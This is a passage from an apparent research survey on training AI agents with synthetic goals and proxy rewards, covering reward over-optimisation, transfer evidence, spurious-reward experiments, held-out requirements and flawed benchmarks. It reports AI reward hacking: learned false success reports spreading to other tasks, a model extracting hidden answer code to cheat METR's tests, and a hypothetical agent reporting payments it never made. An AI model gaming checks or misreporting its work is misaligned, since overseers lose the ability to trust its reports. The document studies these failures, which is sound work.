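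Now suppose the proxy gives the correct rewards for the common state and the goal, but gives a small positive reward, $M/20$, for the instrumental state, because being there usually means the goal is close. Take $M = 20$ and a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal needs 102 steps per round on average. It earns a true reward of 19 per round, or 0.19 per step, and a proxy reward of 21, or 0.21 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, so maximising the proxy leads to staying there, even though the true reward of −1 per step is the worst possible result.

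If the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 15, a round takes 17 steps and going for the goal earns a proxy reward of 1.24 per step, so the same proxy produces the right behaviour. According to Marklund and colleagues, the failure occurs because the agent can reach the valuable state only rarely and can spend as long as it likes in a state that is useful only for reaching the valuable one.

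This is relevant to judges that give partial credit, because rewarding an agent every time it opens the right app could teach it to open the app again and again. Explorer-Zero's partial credit seems safer because it depends on the share of subtasks completed, so repeating a subtask adds nothing. Marklund and colleagues also show that the error can arise when reward models learn from human choices. People often prefer a situation because of what they expect to follow from it, but a standard reward model treats this preference as a reward for the situation itself.

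In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent capable enough to maximise a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. They give conditions under which such an agent does far worse than one acting at random, unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, an agent with the right limit on its capability still achieves something valuable. This supports the fourth view in principle, but it is a theorem about near-perfect optimisation in an abstract model, which is very different from a few hundred training steps in an app suite.

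Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Every method described here for finding the breaking point requires some knowledge of the true reward, which supports their first claim. They also think it plausible that strong optimisation does harm by default, because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow. The evidence for this is weaker. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution, which few people have measured for real judges, and the true score fell in only about a fifth of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues.

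### When learned reward hacking spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking learned in training environments had spread to a model's other behaviour. Faulty scoring on some tasks may therefore also damage an agent's pursuit of target goals on other tasks.

Suppose an agent learns on 5% of its training tasks that falsely reporting success earns full marks. This would not harm the target objective if the habit stayed confined to those tasks and users never asked for anything like them. But if the habit spreads, the agent may also give false reports on payments, even though its judge scored every payment task correctly, so the share of faulty tasks does not limit the harm. In the earlier notation, training on goal $h$ with a wrong reward can lower the true value of a different goal $g$.

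More varied training goals don't solve this problem. Developers use them to help agents generalise from one task to another, but a habit of exploiting checks can generalise too. This is also a reason to remove tasks with exploitable checks, even when those tasks are few and unlike anything users ask for.

### What stopping early cannot repair

When the training score rises and the target score stays flat, the cause may not be over-optimisation. In the four-family example, every reward was correct and the agent did get better at family D, but no user asked for family D goals. In over-optimisation, the agent's true success on the training goals stops rising. A better judge would help with over-optimisation but would make no difference in the four-family example.

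A target score can rise and then fall even when the rewards are correct. Suppose the agent first improves on families A and B, from 0.40 to 0.45, and loses its skill at C only later, as it continues to practise D. The target score would rise from 0.40 to 0.44, then return to 0.40. Stopping at the peak would preserve the 0.04 gain but leave the agent at 0.40 on family C, because it never practised C. Adding tasks from C would protect the gain and allow further improvement.

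Karwowski and colleagues' geometry shows where stopping can and cannot help with the wrong goals. Since the target objective weights goal $g$ by $p_{\text{target}}(g)$, one can also write it as a sum over training goals in which the rewards for $g$ are multiplied by $p_{\text{target}}(g)/p_{\text{train}}(g)$. Wrong weights then look like a wrong reward. In the money and music example, the multipliers are 7 for money and 1/3 for music. If success on each kind of request is a single coordinate, the angle between the training and target directions is about 42 degrees, even with a perfect judge. A stopping rule could allow for that angle if the developer knew it. For a goal missing from training, the multiplier would require dividing by zero, and no angle describes the error. (This extension is original.)

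The fourth view also conflicts with the result that wrong weights do no harm at the optimum, because that result holds only if training runs to the end. Suppose $C_{\text{cov}} = 2$ and a developer stops when the proxy shortfall is still 0.10 and the scoring error $e$ is 0.02. By the coverage bound, the target shortfall is then at most 2 × (0.10 + 0.04) = 0.28. Further training that removes the proxy shortfall raises this bound to 0.60 if $e$ grows to 0.15, but lowers it to 0.08 if $e$ stays at 0.02. Stopping early is therefore better when the judge is easy to exploit, but it wastes useful practice when the judge is reliable.

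## First point of dispute: do gains on target goals come from the training goals?

When an agent trains on made-up tasks and then does better on real requests, the tasks may have taught it a skill that carries over, or its base model may already have had the ability and almost any further training might have brought it out. Better training goals should produce better agents if the tasks taught the skill, but the choice of goals matters little if training only brought out an existing one. In that case, improvement will also stop at the limit of what the base model could already do.

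Users benefit equally in both cases, but the difference matters to developers who are deciding whether to pay for better goals or trying to predict how the agent will handle unfamiliar requests. One way to look for transfer is to test agents in environments left out of training. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the test goals differ from the training goals and on what the trained agent is compared with.

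### Testing in unfamiliar environments

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an AI agent that built 1,827 small environments with 4,417 tasks. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent collected data from the internet, stored them in a database and wrote functions to query it. It then wrote a simple task, a program to solve it and a program to check the solution, and made the task harder in stages. One task, which is hard to solve but easy for a program to check, asks for a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant and keeps to spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel.

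To test whether training on the synthetic tasks improves performance on other tasks, DeepSeek took a version of its model from before reinforcement learning and trained it only on the synthetic tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks: τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test tool use through a shared protocol. Reinforcement learning only in search and coding environments did not improve the scores of a related model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, on these benchmarks.

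According to DeepSeek, its reinforcement learning never included the environments or tools of these benchmarks. But the training tasks were similar to the benchmark tasks. An airline's customer-service agent, like the trip planner, has to call functions, search a database and meet a list of conditions. The test therefore shows transfer to new tools, but not to a very different kind of task.

The failure of search and coding practice is evidence against the idea that almost any training would produce the gains. The evidence is limited because DeepSeek doesn't report whether the two models had equal amounts of training, so they may have differed in more than their training goals. The report shows the gains as curves without giving figures in the text, and the experiment has no run with random rewards. DeepSeek also kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, so training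 may have turned rare successes into reliable ones. The finished model's scores can't settle the dispute either, because the synthetic environments supplied only about 5% of its roughly 85,000 agent tasks.

Other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) says that DeepSeek and other developers don't release their synthetic data, which makes comparisons difficult. But *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an open-source system that generated 1,000 environments, covering areas such as shopping, finance and travel. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) released 6,800 environments with 79,925 tasks that a program can check. Qwen3 models trained on recorded runs from these environments improved on several benchmarks, including some that use real services. Castellani and colleagues conclude that the skills "may transfer to some real environments".

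DeepSeek has since moved its training goals closer to real use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes tasks built from failures that employees reported in their work with the models. This is sensible for a developer, but it makes transfer harder to demonstrate, because a later gain on users' requests may come from training on nearly the same requests.

*SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that plays video games and can train itself in new ones. The agent is a version of the language model Gemini Flash-Lite that sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. It first learns largely from recordings of people playing. In a new game, one Gemini model then sets tasks, another scores videos of the attempts from 0 to 100 (50 or more counts as success), and the agent trains on its own scored attempts. The SIMA team tested this self-training in ASKA, a Viking survival game,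 and in photorealistic worlds generated by the model Genie 3.

| Training goals | Test goals | Result | Scoring of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of tasks in ASKA | The same tasks | Successful on under a quarter of tasks at first, on all of them later | The Gemini model used in training |
| Gemini's own tasks in ASKA, aimed at skills for advancing in the game | Advancing through the game on a person's instructions | Got much further than before, and built a shelter within an hour | Milestones in the game |
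| Finding things in urban Genie 3 worlds | Finding things in natural Genie 3 worlds | Better on most test tasks | The Gemini model used in training |

Only the Genie 3 experiment tested the agent in environments it had not practised in, and even there the activity was the same. For example, an agent that had practised finding a lollipop in a sweet shop was tested on reaching a red mushroom. Because the same model scored both sets of tasks, learning what that model scores highly would also have raised both scores. The agent could already navigate such worlds before the extra practice, and the experiment had no control agent trained with shuffled scores to show how much any training would have helped.

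SIMA 2 gained much of its skill at games through training, however. Without training on games, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on their prompts. But SIMA 2 learned this skill mostly from human play, so the comparison shows what demonstrations can teach and provides little evidence about self-made goals. Learning the games also made the agent worse at other tasks. Its scores were 15% lower than the base model's on competition mathematics, 20% lower on science questions and 8% lower on coding. The SIMA team considers these losses modest, but they are a case of interference between goals.

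In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) tested two distances. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the actor, played text games. A second copy, the reflector, read records of the actor's attempts and rewrote the actor's instructions for future games. The researchers trained only the reflector, rewarding it when the actor did better on the same games with the new instructions.

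In the nearer test, the reflector trained on some types of task and then wrote instructions for other types in the same benchmark. In the household game ALFWorld, for example, it trained on heating tasks and wrote instructions for cooling tasks. The trained reflector did better than an untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the reflector read three attempts before each rewrite, the actor's success rate on cooling tasks was 49.2% with the trained reflector and 42.4% with the untrained one.

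In the more distant test, reflectors trained on MiniHack, a set of grid-world games, wrote instructions for ALFWorld. Averaging the results over ALFWorld's six task types gives these success rates, in per cent:

| Attempts read before each rewrite | Original instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.0 | 52.3 | 43.9 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 48.2 | 54.0 |

The reflector that read three attempts did worse than its untrained counterpart on all six task types, while the one that read five did better than its counterpart on four. Shalev and colleagues suggest that successes were too rare in the smaller batches for the reflector to learn well. Across both versions, the best trained average is only 1.7 points above the best untrained one. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because they describe the best of ten rewritten prompts, chosen by its score on the test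 tasks.

The actor never changed in this study, so every gain in its success rate came from abilities it already had. Even an untrained reflector raised the average by 12 to 16 points. But training taught the reflector to write better instructions, and in the nearer test this skill carried over to new tasks. An improvement can therefore involve both transfer and better use of existing abilities.

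### Gains from random rewards

Most of the evidence that the training signal hardly matters comes from mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, the algorithm AgentEvolver also uses. The experiments kept the problems broadly the same and changed what earned a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of test problems.

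| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Every policy has the same expected score under a coin toss, so the gradient of the proxy objective is zero. There was no progress on the proxy, so the gain can't come from such progress transferring to the target.

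Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to something the model already did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had not changed, this shift alone would have added about 10 of the 21.4 points.

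Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model didn't already use code in a way that helped. Random and wrong rewards had little effect on the Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct rewards.

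Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, a step in GRPO that limits how far a round of training can change the probability of each word. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards should cancel out, because GRPO learns only from differences in score between answers, and random rewards push any given answer up as often as down. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction and a word has a probability of 0.9. Once its probability falls below 0.72, further downward pushes have no effect. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so upward pushes always have an effect. Common habits therefore tend to become more common. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, and separate runs improved or worsened by chance.

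This explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, covers both the explanation and work that contradicts it. That work finds the clipping effect too small to teach a model anything and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are.

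*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds experiments on OLMo-2. Two versions of the model, trained on identical attempts with random rewards, changed by different amounts, so the starting model matters. Training on strings of random symbols also had very different results with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The content of the training tasks can therefore affect a model even when the rewards don't depend on whether it succeeded.

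### Had the models already seen the test?

Another explanation is that the Qwen models had memorised the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From that alone, it reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any question exactly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

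Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work by helping the model retrieve remembered answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and looks for the mechanism inside the network.

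The arithmetic test doesn't quite isolate memory, because long calculations with random numbers differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new to the model, and code that the model can't run may not help much with them. Shao and colleagues found that the model still solved familiar benchmark problems after they changed the numbers, which simple recall of stored answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when they rewrote the story around a problem, so it may have remembered kinds of problems and ways to solve them rather than individual answers.

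Results on newer competition problems fit both explanations. On AIME 2025, which was released after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct-answer reward changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the correct-answer reward did clearly better. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct-answer rewards added 15.3. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models.

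Low starting scores also inflate some of these gains. Wu and colleagues show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much better without the official chat template, the standard text that wraps a user's message. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to that level. Shao's group reports in a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose that claims of improved reasoning from training should at least require the trained model to beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

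### What this means for agents built on Qwen2.5

Mai and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, Shalev and colleagues, and *CompassPlay* all trained Qwen2.5 models. In a revised summary of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without really improving their ability. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one, as was done for CuES, can't rule this out. The warning applies most directly to *CompassPlay*'s mathematics results, where the solver did about as well when its proposer had no reward of its own as it did under the difficulty rule.

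The memory explanation is less likely for tool use than for mathematics. The answer to a mathematics problem is always the same, so a model can remember it. An AppWorld task depends on what is in a user's accounts, and the agent passes only if its calls leave those accounts in the right state. Remembered documentation or sample code might still help the agent.

A model that fails almost every task may lack only the right format or a better way to start. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 3.0% of MATH-500 with its usual prompt, but 13.0% when it had to begin with the sentence about Python. So the rise of Zhai and colleagues' 7B model from 1.8% to 23.2% on AppWorld doesn't prove that it learned a new skill.

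Some existing tool-use results are better evidence that the training signal and the goals matter. AgentEvolver barely improved with a plain judge, practice on BFCL barely improved performance on AppWorld, and the simplified Explorer-Zero proposer made its agent worse at ScienceWorld. If almost any training brought out existing skill, all three should have shown large gains. On BFCL, though, AppWorld practice produced most of the gain that BFCL's own synthetic tasks did, so much of that improvement probably didn't depend on the particular goals. How much training teaches new skills rather than bringing out existing ones may differ between benchmarks, and the Qwen mathematics results can't settle this for tool use.

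### An experiment that would decide the matter

The missing comparison would start with one base model and give several copies the same amount of computation but different training. One copy would practise on goals designed for the target environment, with accurate rewards. Another would practise on goals from an unrelated environment, also with accurate rewards. A third would practise on the designed goals with random rewards. All would face the same target tasks, scored by tests that play no part in training. These results are invented:

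| Training | Success on target tasks |
|---|---|
| None, usual prompt | 20% |
| None, best prompt found | 26% |
| Designed goals, random rewards | 28% |
| Unrelated goals, accurate rewards | 33% |
| Designed goals, accurate rewards | 45% |

The usual report would give a gain of 25 points. The designed goals raise the score 12 points more than unrelated ones, and accurate rewards raise it 17 points more than random ones. Training with random rewards adds 8 points, but a better prompt alone would add 6 of those. These differences overlap, so they don't add up to 25. If all three trained copies had instead scored about 45%, the design of the goals and rewards would have contributed almost nothing.

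A fourth copy should train on unrelated goals with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found that the content of the tasks can matter even without useful rewards, so some of the random-reward copy's score in the table may come from the designed goals. Comparing that score with the fourth copy's would show how much.

The experiment would need to be repeated with Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, because a result for one family may reflect only that family's earlier training. The target tasks should be newer than the models and should vary any feature that might distinguish the intended goal from an accidental one. For example, CoinRun agents did well on new levels until researchers moved the coin, which had always been at the end of the level during training.

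Detecting small differences would require many runs. If scores varied as much between runs as *CompassPlay*'s did in mathematics (a standard deviation of 2.87 points), an experiment would need about 15 runs of each kind of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take only a few.

The same set-up could test whether a greater variety of environments helps. Researchers could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments from the open *Agent World Model* collection, keeping the total number of attempts fixed. If agents learn transferable skills from variety, their scores in unseen environments should keep rising with the number of training environments. If training mostly brings out what the model can already do, ten environments should work nearly as well as a thousand.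 An early plateau could also mean that the added environments were too similar to the earlier ones, so researchers would have to measure how much the environments differ.

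## Second point of dispute: can transfer be checked when the target is not observed?

The experiment just outlined and every demonstration of transfer described so far require target tasks and tests to score them. For example, Mai and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues kept the target from their agents during training but could still measure the result on benchmarks. A developer whose users have not yet asked for anything can't make that measurement.

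One response is to trust a recipe because it has worked elsewhere. CuES produced gains in all three environments where its designers tried it. But even if those environments had been a random sample, three successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with failure in up to 63% of environments. The opposite response is that a developer must check transfer again for each new target, which requires some way to check it.

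Exploring the environment is not enough to learn the target distribution, although Zhai and colleagues describe open-ended exploration as a way to "effectively estimate" it. Suppose one company's users mostly want help with money, another's mostly want help with music, and both groups use the same suite of apps. The states, actions and transitions are identical, so an agent cannot tell the two targets apart by exploring. Knowledge of what users want has to come from people, for example through the environment profile.

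### What a list of requests would leave open

Suppose the developer has a list of real requests but no record of the right outcomes. For classifiers, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that such a list is not enough to determine accuracy on the target, even with complete knowledge of the training distribution. The developer can work out accuracy only if the training data and the target inputs together determine the correct labels. They do if every kind of target input also occurs in training and keeps the same correct label. Without some assumption of this sort, no method of estimating accuracy works for every way the target might differ from training.

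Letting a classifier output a set of possible labels instead of a single one doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the set must contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that without labelled target data or further assumptions, a method that always meets this requirement must, in the worst case, include at least 90% of all labels on average, or at least 18 labels out of a possible 20.

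The dispute is therefore about which assumptions are reasonable. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) makes a weaker assumption than full coverage, namely that the correct rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few features of the input. The training and target distributions then need to match only on those features.

In the paper's example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. If the network ignores that pixel, it will still work on a photograph where the pixel is yellow. But a network that reverses its answer whenever the pixel is yellow would have done equally well in training. The theorem gives no guarantee for that network, because it relies on a feature whose distribution has changed.

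An app-suite agent that always picks the first search result has the same fault. A developer can find out which features the agent relies on by changing one feature at a time. These experiments can't show which features determine the right action for users' requests, because that is a fact about the unobserved target. The theorem also concerns single classifications, but an agent makes a long series of choices that affect what it sees next.

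### Holding out requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) contains the most developed positive proposal. It builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to do well on new examples from the same source. Its version, Aligned-PAC learning, concerns whether a model that meets some requirements will also meet new ones.

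A requirement has a loss, a distribution and a threshold. The loss measures how badly a run went, from 0 to 1. The distribution is over the situations the requirement covers, and the threshold is the highest acceptable average loss. For the app-suite agent, one requirement might be that at most 2% of payment requests end in a wrong payment, and another that at most 10% of playlists contain a song the user didn't ask for.

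Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate the purpose of the thresholds with self-driving cars. A model trained to imitate human drivers can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving on wide roads more accurately, while getting worse at rare hazards. If imitation and hazard avoidance are separate requirements, better imitation stops counting once it reaches its threshold, and it can't make up for collisions. The hazard requirement is also measured on its own distribution of situations, so it can matter however rarely hazards occur on the road.

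The developer draws some requirements from a population $\mathcal{T}$ for training and tests the model on others. Let $\bar\ell_t(\pi)$ be the policy's average loss on requirement $t$ and $\tau_t$ the threshold. The violation is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't, written $[\bar\ell_t(\pi) - \tau_t]_+$. With $n$ training requirements, the misalignment gap is

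$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\bar\ell_t(\pi) - \tau_t\big]_+^2}_{\text{whole population}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\bar\ell_{t_i}(\pi) - \tau_{t_i}\big]_+^2}_{\text{training requirements}}.$$

A large positive gap means that the training requirements make the agent look better than it is. A small gap alone does not show that the agent does well, because an agent can fail everywhere to the same degree. If every threshold is 0.1 and the agent's loss is 0.9 on every requirement, both averages are 0.64 and the gap is zero. When the gap is small, the agent does well on the population only if its violations on the training requirements are also small.

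### How large the test has to be

To estimate the gap, a developer draws $N$ new requirements from the population, tests the agent on $k$ fresh examples of each, and averages the squared violations. The developer then does the same with $N$ draws from the training requirements, where repeats are allowed, and subtracts the results. According to the first validation theorem, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true gap with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

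$$k \ge 1/\epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad N \ge 8\,\epsilon^{-2}\ln(4/\delta).$$

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the test needs 3,506 fresh requirements. Each of the two estimates uses 10 examples per requirement, for a total of 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. Each estimate can be off by 0.025 because it uses a limited number of requirements, and by another 0.025 because it uses only 10 examples of each, so the difference between the two estimates can be off by 0.1.

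Using few examples biases the result, and testing more requirements would not remove that bias. Suppose an agent's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 0.5, so that the agent just meets the requirement. In a test with 10 examples, the average loss will sometimes exceed 0.5 and count as a violation. When the average is below 0.5, the violation is recorded as zero rather than negative, so it does not offset the false violations. The average squared violation in such tests is 0.0125, although the true value is zero.

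An error of 0.1 also allows substantial violations. If the agent meets every training requirement and the estimated gap is zero, its average squared violation over the population could still be 0.1. This would happen if it broke a tenth of the requirements as badly as possible and met the rest, or if it exceeded every threshold by 0.32. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 70 million examples, a thousand times as many as an error of 0.1 requires.

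Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore give an improved estimator, whose required number of examples grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon^3$. It tests many requirements on one example each, which gives a biased estimate. It then corrects the bias with smaller groups of requirements, tested on 2, 4, 8 and more examples each. Each correction compares a requirement's score on all its examples with the average of its scores on the two halves. Most of the random error cancels in this comparison, so only a few requirements have to be tested on many examples. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor.

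Because of that constant factor, the improved estimator would need about 4 million examples for an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, using the sample sizes specified in the proof. The simple method needs 70,120. By the same calculation, the improved estimator needs fewer examples than the simple method only for errors below about 0.0015. A better analysis might reduce these numbers, but as published the improvement is mainly theoretical.

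A simpler test in the same paper looks more practical. The developer fixes a margin, draws requirements and accepts the agent only if it passes all of them. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each (2,100 in total), an agent that misses more than 10% of the population's requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test may reject good agents, since one that only just meets a requirement can fail it by chance. In every version, the developer must choose the agent before testing it. If the result influences which agent to release, the developer needs new requirements for the next test.

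### Combining models to meet every requirement

The paper also covers training. Suppose one model fails 2% of payment requests and 14% of playlist requests, another does the reverse, and the requirements allow at most 10% failures on each kind. Each model breaks one requirement. A system that picks between the two models with equal probability for every request fails 8% of each kind and meets both requirements.

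Proxy-boosting builds such mixtures. In each round, the developer trains a model on a weighted mix of the training requirements, tests it on fresh examples, and raises the weight of the requirements it does badly on. The theorem assumes that a single model could meet almost every requirement in the population with some margin, and that training always produces a model close to the best one for the current weights. Under these assumptions, after enough rounds, a random choice among the trained models meets every training requirement on average.

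With 100 requirements, 0.1 of usable slack and a 5% failure probability, the stated condition calls for 24,355 rounds, each with its own trained model, which is infeasible for large language models. The result also does not cover unseen requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it will satisfy new ones.

### Where the requirements come from

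All these guarantees depend on drawing requirements independently from a population that represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that their guarantees are relative to the chosen population, and that constructing it is an open problem. If the requirements are not drawn this way, the theorem applies only to the agent's performance on the requirements the developer wrote down.

In the four-family example, family C made up 20% of users' requests and never appeared in the training tasks. If the generator that missed C also writes the requirements, C will be missing from the test as well. The agent could meet every requirement, and the estimated gap could be zero, while its average squared violation on what users want is as high as 0.2. A test with a million requirements would give the same false assurance. The total variation bound applies here as it did to goals: if the chosen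 population is at distance $d$ from the right one, the average violation can be wrong by up to $d$. (This step is original.)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements from a description of the intended behaviour, but warn that it may share blind spots with the model being tested. Suppose the only evidence of payment used in every requirement is the model's own report. A model that has learned to report payments it never made will pass the held-out requirements as easily as the training ones.

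The theorem also requires independent draws from a fixed population. CuES checks a list of earlier goals to avoid repeats, so each new goal depends on the previous ones. A proposer that adapts to the solver, as in Explorer-Zero, has no fixed population. A fixed generator with fresh randomness for each requirement would meet these conditions, but it would lose the adaptation that made these systems effective.

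Aligned-PAC learning still improves on a plain list of training tasks, because people can often state what an agent must not do before they know how often the situation will come up. Held-out requirements can also catch an agent that has learned to pass particular checks, as long as the new checks work differently. But the method replaces the unknown target distribution with an unknown distribution of requirements, and a developer who could sample from that would already have some information about the target.

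### A benchmark is a second proxy

Researchers who test transfer on a benchmark avoid these difficulties by using it in place of the target. But a benchmark has its own tasks and scoring, so the difference between a benchmark score and the target objective splits into a goal term and a reward term, as it did for the training score.

A June report by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, shows how large the reward term can be. METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

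| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

All three rows cover the same tasks and model. The usual rule may underrate the model, since it might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It based its view of the model partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. The choice of rule also affects comparisons with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule puts the model roughly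 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

Benchmarks can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with solutions checked by hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function whose name was not in the problem description, which caused many valid solutions to fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

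The flawed problems number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%. Memorization, in contrast, raised scores. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

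The audit examined only problems that a model kept failing, so it was suited to finding tests that are too strict but likely to miss tests that are too lenient. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. This time, human reviewers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

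The AppWorld and BFCL results still have some value despite these faults, because a program that inspects a user's accounts is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model that reads the record of a run. A gain on both the training score and the benchmark is therefore better evidence than a gain on either alone. But that evidence is about the benchmark's tasks, and nobody has measured how closely those tasks resemble the requests of a particular company's users.

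### What each view could verify

How much a developer can check depends on what they know about the target, and the four views differ on how to use that information.

| View | No target data | A small sample of requests with known right outcomes | Delayed feedback from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-designed training goals | Whether the tasks can be carried out and how much they differ | How close the tasks are to real requests, and success on the sample | Which kinds of request the generator missed |
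| Reference set | Nothing about relevance | Gains on a part of the sample kept out of task selection | Whether the reference set is out of date |
| Training for the worst case | Estimated regret within the chosen range of goals | Whether real requests fall inside that range | Failures from outside the range |
| Limited optimisation | How far the agent has moved from its starting policy | A large fall in real success during training | A fall in real success after release |

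Developers without target data can estimate the reward term, provided people can recognise success. They can pay people to check a random sample of the agent's runs on the training goals, and repeat this as the agent changes. These checks measure the judge's errors without requiring any knowledge of what users want. Developers cannot estimate the goal term, for which even CuES's energy distance needs original tasks.

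An assurance of low regret covers only the range the developer chose, and it doesn't show whether deploying the agent helps. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that comparing an agent with the best possible one can't separate beneficial results from harmful ones. They propose comparing the results of deploying the agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose the best policy handles 100% of payments correctly, users manage 95% by hand and the agent manages 90%. The agent's regret is only 0.10, yet users would be better off without it.

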